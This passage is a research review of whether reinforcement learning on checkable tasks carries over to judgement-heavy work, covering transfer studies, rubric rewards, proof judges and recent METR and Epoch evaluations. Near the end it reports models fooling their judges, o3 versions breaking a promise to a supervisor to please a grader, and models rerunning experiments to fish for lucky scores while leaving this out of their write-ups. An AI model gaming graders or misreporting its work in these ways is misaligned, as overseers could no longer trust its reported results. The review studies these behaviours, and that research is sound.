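Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They measured transfer by taking the average relative improvement on a group of tests and dividing it by the average relative improvement on mathematics:

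transfer index = 100 × (average gain on other tests) / (average gain on mathematics)

For each test, the gain is (new score − old score) / old score. RL with a checker scored 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning, including science questions and programming, and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

A test on which the model started badly can easily distort relative gains. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. Instruction following rose only from 69.2 to 70.0, a gain of about 1%. Without CoQA, the index of 29.3 would fall to about 5. The figure of 79.6 depends similarly on a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Transfer was positive on every test but much less even than the two averages suggest.

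Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer. They compared 18 publicly released models with their pre-RL versions. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on a group of tests that included legal, medical and financial questions. Because developers had trained these models in different ways, the researchers also ran their own experiment. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere.

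The gap between mathematics and other tasks widened during training before it settled, and comparisons within families of released models suggested that it was wider for larger models. Both findings are reasons not to assume that leading models, which have had far more RL, show as much transfer as a small Qwen model did after a short run. On the other hand, Hu and colleagues' main starting model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, so it may have had most of the habits that transfer easily before the experiment began.

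The legal and medical tests have answer keys, so the lack of a checker can't explain why models failed to improve on them. These results fit Ord's earlier hypothesis, that RL mainly improves the tasks developers train models on, at least as well as his June distinction between verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. Part of the shortfall on conversation in other experiments may therefore arise because conversation differs so much from mathematics.

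### Why some gains carry over

The simplest explanation for transfer is that some habits, such as double-checking, help with many different tasks. Huan and colleagues looked for the words whose use changed most after training. RL on mathematics mainly affected logical words such as "But" and "So", while training the model to imitate worked solutions also changed many unrelated words. The model's average score on tasks that need little reasoning was 45.7 before training, 21.1 after imitation training, and 53.2 after RL. A model that writes "But" more often may also be more likely to double-check its last step.

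Some evidence suggests that RLVR mostly strengthens habits a model already has. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it mainly amplifies lines of reasoning that were already dominant early in training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed a model's answers but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. If a model already has a skill, almost any sensible training can bring it out, which would help explain how Yin and colleagues raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4 with just 1,000 chat prompts.

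If RLVR mainly brings out existing skills, the level at which performance on non-verifiable tasks plateaus depends a good deal on pretraining. More RLVR would soon stop helping with a skill that pretraining had barely taught, so the recent improvement in pretraining would also affect that level.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) suggests that RLVR can create new reasoning abilities, not only strengthen existing ones. It tested models on puzzles they had not practised but which were of the same general kind as those in their training. Scores rose by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra. But judging research is quite different from solving algebra puzzles, so these gains may not extend to it.

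*R2-Write* (2026) compared Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1 with counterparts that answer without reasoning at length. The reasoning models were better at creative writing, but their advantage was much smaller than in mathematics. Two papers from early 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about theory of mind, a soft skill that Anthropic says models have already acquired. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that RLVR makes models more consistent without giving them new ways to reason about what people believe.

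*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on such tasks. DeepSeek-R1 did much better when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the options may have contributed to its errors. These comparisons are between finished models that can differ in several ways, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

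### Qualities the checker ignores

A checker that reads only the final answer can still change how a model writes, because some ways of writing lead to correct answers more often than others. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, worked out what should happen in a simplified model of training. For any one problem, the share of answers that the trained model writes in a given style is proportional to

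old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

where μ is the chance of a correct answer in that style. The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, and a smaller β allows a bigger change.

Suppose a model writes half its solutions like a textbook and half in the voice of a small child. The textbook style gives the right answer 80% of the time and the child's voice 20%. With β at about 0.22, e^(1/β) is 100, so the terms in square brackets are 80.2 and 20.8. After training, the model would use the textbook style 79% of the time and the child's voice 21%, even though the training did not directly reward either style.

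If the two styles had been equally accurate, their shares would have stayed at one half, because training on correctness neither favors nor discourages a quality that has no effect on it. This fits Yin and colleagues' results well. RLVR improved conversation to the extent that a good reply depends on the same things as a correct solution, and improving the other qualities of a good reply required a reward model.

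Oh and colleagues then tested whether RLVR makes models worse at playing a character. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on such problems rose from 83.5% to 86.1%, but its score for staying in character on a separate role-playing test fell from 3.19 to 3.06. This drop was small, about 4%, and much smaller than the drop from training the model to imitate written solutions, which lowered the score to 2.53.

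The researchers largely avoided the harm without changing the reward. They put a randomly chosen character description before each mathematics problem and still checked only the answer. The role-playing score rose to 3.41, above its starting value, and accuracy on mathematics was 86.4%. Evidently, RLVR can preserve or even improve a quality that its checker doesn't measure, provided that the prompts make the model practise showing it.

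Yin and colleagues observed a larger loss. Their chat-trained copy scored 61.2 on AlpacaEval, but a second round of training, on mathematics with a checker, reduced this to 52.2. When the second round used the multi-subject questions instead, the score only fell to 60.4. The loss therefore probably came more from the narrowness of the training than from the use of a checker. The copy's Arena-Hard score didn't fall in the mathematics round, so the loss was not general.

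RLVR may also make models' outputs less varied. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) tracked models over 200 steps of training and found a steady decline in the range of their words, logic and meaning. This may do no harm in a mathematics problem, where one good method is enough, but it could hurt research, where a team may want many different ideas to try. The agents in Anthropic's August follow-up, which kept proposing the same technique for reducing flattery, may be an example, although no experiment has shown that RLVR was the cause.

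### Practice on more kinds of task

If Amodei's comparison with pretraining holds, RL should generalise better as developers add more kinds of task. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They gathered problems with automatic checks from six areas, then trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one area at a time, and on a mixture of all six.

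The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained on something else. It improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting what a program would do, and questions about tables only when it was trained in the same area. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three. They then trained models on a larger, mixed collection of 92,000 examples, and these beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% across 17 tests. Variety clearly helped, though much of the benefit may have come from training on each of the tested areas.

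They also found that choosing problems of suitable difficulty made a model better in the area it practised but reduced transfer to other areas. A developer that selects training problems to raise a model's mathematics scores could therefore be narrowing its improvement.

*Gym-V* (2026) found that training on a broad collection of visual tasks tended to improve performance in other categories, while narrow training could reduce it. The harm was greatest when a model learned a default strategy that worked in one category but was wrong in another. Transfer was rarer and more fragile in games that took several turns, which is not encouraging for transfer to research projects that take hundreds of steps.

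Studies disagree about which subjects help which others. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested transfer between mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. For each trained model, they calculated a level of accuracy that it would almost certainly reach on new problems. This level was higher than the original model's accuracy in nine of the twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped most, putting the level for general knowledge 25.9 points above the original accuracy, while training on the other subjects did little for mathematics or made it worse.

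*When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on other subjects easily harmed models' performance in mathematics and science, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found that it helped. The studies used different models and data, so there is probably no general rule about which subjects transfer well.

The experiments above all test transfer between tasks that have checkers. The most useful comparison for transfer to tasks without checkers is between Yin and colleagues' two RLVR runs, one on mathematics alone and one on many subjects. Training on many subjects gave higher scores on both AlpacaEval (35.1, against 29.9 for mathematics alone) and Arena-Hard (65.9, against 64.2). Variety helped, as Amodei would expect, but it closed only about a sixth of the gap between the mathematics run and chat training on AlpacaEval, and about a ninth on Arena-Hard.

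Nobody has run a comparable experiment on research judgement. If Cheng and colleagues are right that training on other skills improves a skill only when pretraining has covered it well, judgement could be one of the harder skills to improve this way. Researchers write down little of the judgement they use, so pretraining data may contain few examples of it.

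## Rewarding tasks that have no automatic check

Models can practise non-verifiable tasks directly, as long as something other than a simple program supplies the reward. Ord's guess would be much safer if they could improve at these tasks only through transfer. Yin and colleagues used a reward model for the copies they trained on chat, and other groups have since tried direct practice on harder work, including mathematical proofs and research plans. In most of these methods, people supply some judgement and a model applies it many thousands of times, so the results depend on how good that judgement is and how faithfully the model reproduces it.

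### Learning a reward from comparisons

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so a reward model learns from pairs. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example in which one model named Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes, and the person preferred that answer. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and training fits the scores to people's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula:

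P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points more, 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero and no maximum.

RL then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average of r(x, y) − τ × (distance from the original model)

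The distance measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and τ sets the size of the penalty. A large τ protects against the reward model's mistakes, but it also limits how much the language model can learn.

Rearranging the first formula shows where improvement would stop. If a share p of people prefer A, the fitted difference in scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose A is the better answer but people can't tell, so half choose each. The difference is then zero, and training doesn't push the model towards either answer. If 60% choose B because it sounds more confident, the difference is about −0.4 and training pushes the model towards the worse answer. Improvement therefore stops roughly where people can no longer tell which answer is better. That point may still be well above what the same people could write themselves.

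### Marking against a rubric

A preference doesn't record why someone preferred an answer. A rubric does, in a sense, because it lists what a good answer to a particular request should contain. A model marks each item separately. In the basic version described by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. RLVR is the special case with one criterion, a match with the known answer.

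Suppose a model has to summarise a trial of a sleeping pill for a family doctor. The trial had 240 participants, and those who took the pill fell asleep nine minutes sooner than those on a placebo. But a third of the people on the pill dropped out, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The model writes two summaries, and a judge marks each against five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
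|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the size of the main effect | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Says what the pill was compared with | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the number of participants | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions a limitation | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids unexplained jargon | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.54** |

Summary A reports the nine minutes and gives as its limitation that the trial took place in only one country. Summary B explains that so many people stopped taking the pill that the trial can't show whether it works. B is more useful to the doctor, but RL would make summaries like A more likely.

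The rubric doesn't cover which limitation matters most, whether the emphasis fits the evidence, or whether the trial was worth a doctor's time. Adding a criterion about the dropouts would fix the first gap, but only if the person or model writing the rubric had already noticed the problem.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on medical questions with several kinds of reward. They tested it on 1,000 other conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors. In the rubric versions below, the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave one overall mark, which generally worked better than adding up the criteria's weights.

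| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but a reference answer alone produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. In related experiments, using the same checklist for every question worked poorly. The improvement seems to have come mainly from giving the judge information about what a good answer to each particular question would contain. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o mini both assigned the rewards and graded the tests, so the gains may partly reflect how that model grades.

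Developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which the combination did better than either alone.

### Training a model to plan research

The experiment closest to research judgement comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had a model extract a research goal from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan should meet. They then trained another model, Qwen3-30B, to write plans for these goals, and used a frozen copy of it to grade them. The copy was no more capable than the model it was training, but it was given the criteria, and grading a plan with the criteria is easier than writing one without them.

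Twenty-five experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 new goals, with three experts judging each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the original's. The trained model did better on soundness (preferred 72.5% of the time) and on likely results (73.4%). It did worse on clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%), probably because the grader was bad at judging whether a plan wasted effort.

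This is good evidence that direct training can improve work that no program can check, although the experts only read the plans and nobody carried them out. The training also didn't teach the model to choose which questions to pursue, which is an important part of research judgement. Each goal came from a published paper, and Goel and colleagues deliberately left decisions about novelty and value to human researchers.

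### Written proofs

Another approach is to replace an open question with one that has a known answer. Developers can ask a model what score an expert gave a proof, rather than whether the proof is good, so that a program can check the answer. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project made the same substitution when it scored predictions of people's preferences. Developers can use this method to train a judge by RLVR, then use the judge to reward another model.

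In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians first marked a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge learned to write out its objections to a proof before giving a mark, and part of its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its own mark and s the expert's. A judge could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark for invented reasons, so a second judge checked whether the objections were real. The trained judge then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs.

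Experts marked the final system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Some of this success came from using a lot of computation after training to write and revise many proofs for each problem.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of what RL contributed. The researchers trained a copy of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model, on 9,597 proof problems, with a model judge supplying the reward. The original and the trained copy attempted 30 olympiad problems using the same search procedure. A jury of three models from other companies gave the original 162 points out of 210 and the trained copy 180. Official graders later gave a system combining three versions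 of Nemotron 30 points out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

OpenAI had made a broader claim in July 2025, when OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had "developed new techniques that make LLMs a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes these as general-purpose RL techniques that don't use formal proof-checking software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that the company's experimental model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, as graded by three former IMO winners.

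A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* replied that success on proofs couldn't show whether the method was general, since it might have worked only because proofs are fundamentally easy to verify. Alexander Wei, one of the OpenAI researchers, partly conceded this in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, saying that people agree more readily about a proof than about a poem. He hoped the methods would carry over to other fields.

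The commenter's objection is fair. Each step in a proof either follows or doesn't, so careful readers tend to agree. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two experts graded the same solutions, each with a maximum score of seven, their scores were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

The experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues agreed much less. All three preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. If each expert had picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time regardless of the goal, they would have agreed on about 37 goals, because 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. The experts generally preferred the trained model's plans but showed no sign of agreeing on which ones were better. Tied ratings may have hidden some agreement. RL's success with proofs shows that it can work without an automatic check, but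 not that it works equally well when experts disagree.

### What happens when the judge is wrong

Even for proofs, model judges are less reliable than people. Ospanov and colleagues had 20 models grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 American olympiad. Most of the solutions contained deliberately added errors. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The two experts reached 0.76 with each other, and no model did as well.

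A judge's mistakes matter more as the work gets harder. Moshkov and colleagues checked what happened when the original Nemotron judged each proof eight times and approved it only if all eight marks were perfect. Going by the outside jury's marks, it still approved 31.6% of incorrect proofs and rejected 22.8% of correct ones. Suppose those rates stay the same while the problems get harder:

| Share of proofs that are correct | Share of approved proofs that are correct |
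|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 21% |

In the second case, most of the rewards would go to incorrect proofs, even though the judge was as accurate as before. The sample included many proofs that were hard to judge, so its real error rates may be lower. A stricter panel of two trained copies that had to agree 16 times out of 16 approved only 1.1% of incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of correct ones.

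Adding more judges doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. At IMO 2026, both Nemotron's own judges and the outside jury estimated the system's score at about 32, two points too high. The whole difference came from two problems that the official graders had given one point each. In earlier tests, a proof with a wrong answer passed all 24 judgements, even though a counterexample could refute it.

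### Learning to please the judge

In the research-plan experiment, the grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps, scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer showed the same improvement. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have raised the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the version of the trained model from step 100.

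Judges that reason before giving a mark seem harder to fool, at least at first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the marks of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used those judges to train other models. When the judges gave marks immediately, the trained models eventually earned higher rewards from them but lower marks from gpt-oss-120b. When the judges reasoned first, the trained models also earned very high marks from gpt-oss-120b.

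The researchers then read the answers and found that the models had learned to persuade judges to give high marks to responses that didn't do the task. The method also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. One small Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above far stronger models. The scores alone would have looked like remarkable progress on a non-verifiable task. Any measure that relies on a model's judgment, including Anthropic's session success rate, could be misled in the same way.

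Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL makes a model follow what it believes its grader wants in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one RL run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

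| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leaders. The versions differed much less in conflicts between users and leaders, so the change was specific to the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but the evidence from the other two was mixed.

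The invented documents described a grader for RLVR, so the problem isn't limited to model judges. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's blog by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes a late version of the model that was asked for a random odd number. The model answered 4 after finding a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

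But learning whatever the grader rewards has worse consequences when the grader is easier to fool than a program that checks a sum. A model can get a high score for a research plan either by planning well or by exploiting what the grader overlooks.

Even an accurate reward can leave a model with errors that people don't notice. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, trained models to answer questions about images and based the reward on known answers. For one small model, RL removed 53% of the errors on questions where people easily spot a false claim, but only 23% where they struggle to. The remaining errors were therefore harder to spot on average, which fits Ord's suspicion that models learn to avoid the mistakes people can detect. Penalizing errors more heavily on the questions where false claims are hard to spot raised accuracy on them from 44% to 54%,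 but developers can do this only where they already know the right answer.

### Results that arrive too late

Goel and colleagues used rubrics partly because testing research plans by experiment is slow and expensive. During training, the model wrote eight plans for each goal it practised on, which would come to about 55,000 plans for all 6,872 goals. If each plan needed a one-day experiment and a laboratory ran them one at a time, testing them all would take 150 years. In medicine, testing the flawed plans that a model writes early in training would also be unethical.

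Using published papers partly avoids the delay, because a model can learn from experiments that are already done. But papers leave out so many of the choices behind them that they are a poor source of rewards for teaching a model when to give up.

### Do judges improve along with the models?

Judges are models too, so they might improve as fast as the models they train. The best evidence for this comes from Shao and colleagues. As their model got better at writing proofs, some of its mistakes became harder to find, and the team trained the judge further on those proofs. Experts helped mark them at first. In the last two rounds, the marking was fully automated. The judge reviewed each proof many times, and other reviews checked its objections. In quality checks, the automated marks agreed well with experts' marks.

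This works because confirming an error in a proof is easier than finding it, and because repeated searches are more likely to find it than a single search. More computing can therefore produce a better judge without more help from experts.

Other results are less encouraging. After RL training on proof-writing, Nemotron approved 12.4% of incorrect proofs, down from 31.6%. But it also rejected 64.2% of correct proofs, up from 22.8%, so it had become stricter but not clearly more accurate. The Llama model that fooled gpt-oss-120b had only 8 billion parameters, against the judge's 120 billion, so a judge can be fooled by a much smaller model.

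Limits on time and compute also restrict the quality of judges. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs, used a 20-billion-parameter judge because it was faster. Better rubrics can partly make up for a weaker judge. Gunjal and colleagues found that such rubrics brought judges of every size closer to human preferences and helped the smallest judges most.

There is much less evidence that judges are improving outside mathematics. In the research-plan study, a jury of three leading models agreed with the experts' majority view at a kappa of only 0.297. Shao and colleagues' method may not help much here, because a second judge can confirm that a step in a proof fails but can't confirm in the same way that a research question is dull.

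### A plateau set by the quality of judgement

If these methods continue to work, the lack of an automatic check won't by itself hold AI performance on a task at a lower plateau. No simple program can mark a proof in ordinary English, but a model trained with a judge beat the best human score on the Putnam.

A weaker version of Ord's guess is still plausible. Direct training should stop helping once the available judges, human or model, can't tell better work from worse. That limit seems to be high for proofs and lower for research plans, on which experts agree much less. It may be lower still for choosing which questions to study. Better judges or more expert time could raise it.

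Ord expects progress to depend on whether a program can mark the result. If the quality of judgement sets the limit instead, progress should depend more on how closely competent judges agree and how soon they can know the result.

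## How frontier models do on work that calls for judgement

Since June 2026, several groups have tested the strongest AI models on work that depends on judgement. The models generally do worse at this work than at programming and mathematics, and some of what they produce is still not good enough to use. But they now match professionals at forecasting and outperform them at persuasion.

A poor result on a task can mean that a model is worse than people at it today, that it is improving more slowly than at other tasks, or that it is nearing a plateau that more training of the same kind won't lift it above. Testing one model once shows only how well it does now. To measure how fast models are improving, testers have to give the same task to several generations of them. To show a plateau, they have to find that newer models do no better at the task while still getting better at others. Ord made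 a claim about how much these abilities had improved and a guess about the plateau, but most of the tests since June measured how well models did at the time.

### METR's time horizons

METR's major update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the longest tasks as taking about a working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

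The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with an estimate of how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits a logistic curve for each model, which relates the length of a task to the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people, H is the model's time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model has a 50% chance of success. If H is 27 hours and β is 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, the model would complete about 80% of tasks that take people 7 hours and about 20% of those that take 108 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to finish a task that takes a person three working days.

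The human completion times are a weak point in METR's estimates. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That would give a range of 12 to 62 hours for the 27-hour figure.

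METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could still bias its doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. More skilled people would finish faster and make those tasks look shorter than they are, so the real trend would be steeper than METR's.

Fithian found that each doubling of human time adds roughly the same amount of difficulty, except in the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. This offers some reassurance about the trend at longer task lengths, since it gives no sign that the recent growth comes from an easy stretch of the scale. But his analysis came out six weeks before METR's update, so it doesn't establish that the pattern continues through the new tasks.

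The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to apply METR's rate to other kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explained that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. A set of tasks chosen this way will tend to show fast progress. It is less likely to include work that nobody expects AI to master soon, or work that nobody knows how to mark.

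The same note shows how much horizons vary between kinds of work. They were fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved viewing and using a computer screen, partly because the models had poor vision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was only about two minutes. A program can often check whether an online form has been filled in, and anyone can see whether there is coffee in the cup, so difficulty checking the work can't explain most of this gap. A low level of performance in some area therefore supports Ord only if other explanations, such as poor vision, have been ruled out.

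How long a task takes people doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI, either. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices. METR notes that a job's price had no correlation with how often a model succeeded, though better-paid jobs presumably take longer. There may not be a single time horizon for all useful work.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

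METR's update also included more open-ended tasks, some of which depended on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and METR's staff scored the designs. Designing evaluations is METR's daily work, so the staff knew what a good design would look like and how they would use it.

Accounts of the result seem to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

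The two statements can both be true, because a design may just meet a minimum standard of quality and still not be something the staff want to run. On that reading, the best models had come close to producing a useful evaluation by November 2026 but had not produced one.

The level was therefore still low, but it had risen within a year. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are verbal grades, so they can't show whether it rose more slowly than METR's time horizons. If the bar were a score of 50, "clearly below" could mean 40 or 5, which imply very different rates of improvement. Testing Ord's claim that models improve notably less on such tasks requires comparing two rates, and METR has a number for only one of them. Scores on Anthropic's next-step test also rose, but they can't be compared with METR's time horizons either, because they can't be converted into doublings of a time horizon.

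In the other judgement task that press accounts describe, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR had used a similar task, perhaps the same one, in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). That task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, was one of five in the evaluation and draws on a dataset of arguments that already have ratings. METR worked on the evaluation for ten business days without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

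Researchers can score a model's judgement automatically by comparing its ratings of arguments with those already in the dataset. Anthropic also used automatic scoring in place of human assessment in its weak-to-strong project. Developers could train models on such ratings, so if models still rate arguments worse than people do, the reason may be that nobody has tried very hard to teach them. In that case, models could catch up quickly, at least on arguments like those in the dataset. Neither task tests whether a model can invent a good argument, which is harder to score.

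METR is cautious about these results. Faisal notes that there are only a few judgement tasks and that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is much harder to study "and especially to quantify", and he expects trends to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

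The evidence on rates of progress was also thin before METR's update. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, but it cautions that they concentrate on programming and mathematics, which AI companies had deliberately targeted and which are easy to mark automatically. Epoch says progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much, though it did not measure a slower rate.

### Inventing a training method

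A task can have a clear numerical score and still be too hard for the best models. In October 2026 Epoch published a test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026) gives the results, and a summary with the same title (Owen and Bye 2026) describes the test.

The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, and cut off their internet access. Each model could use 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time (GPU-hours). It had to think of an idea, program it, run experiments and interpret the results, then repeat until it had beaten a strong existing method or given up. Epoch measured each model's improvement over that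 method as a share of SDPO's improvement.

Sol got 15% of the way when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Without that adjustment the figure was 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied earlier techniques it had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Epoch then looked at whether models did better when they knew the answer. By the time it finished the write-up, there were newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper.

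| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it after several failed experiments |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Epoch supplied the paper | Still below the paper's score |

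None of them matched the original result. The models therefore had trouble both finding an idea and carrying one out, which is surprising given how well they do on METR's programming tasks. Fable 5.1 may have failed because of poor judgement. Its first few experiments went badly, so it gave up on a method that works. An experienced researcher has to decide many times a year whether a bad result means that the idea is wrong or that the code has a mistake.

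Programs measured how well each method worked and the models could see the scores, so a lack of automatic checks doesn't explain these results. When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, they misused the scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best ones. Scores vary between runs of the same method, so the best run can look like an improvement even when the method is no better. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true score. Their records show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and barely mentioned them in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

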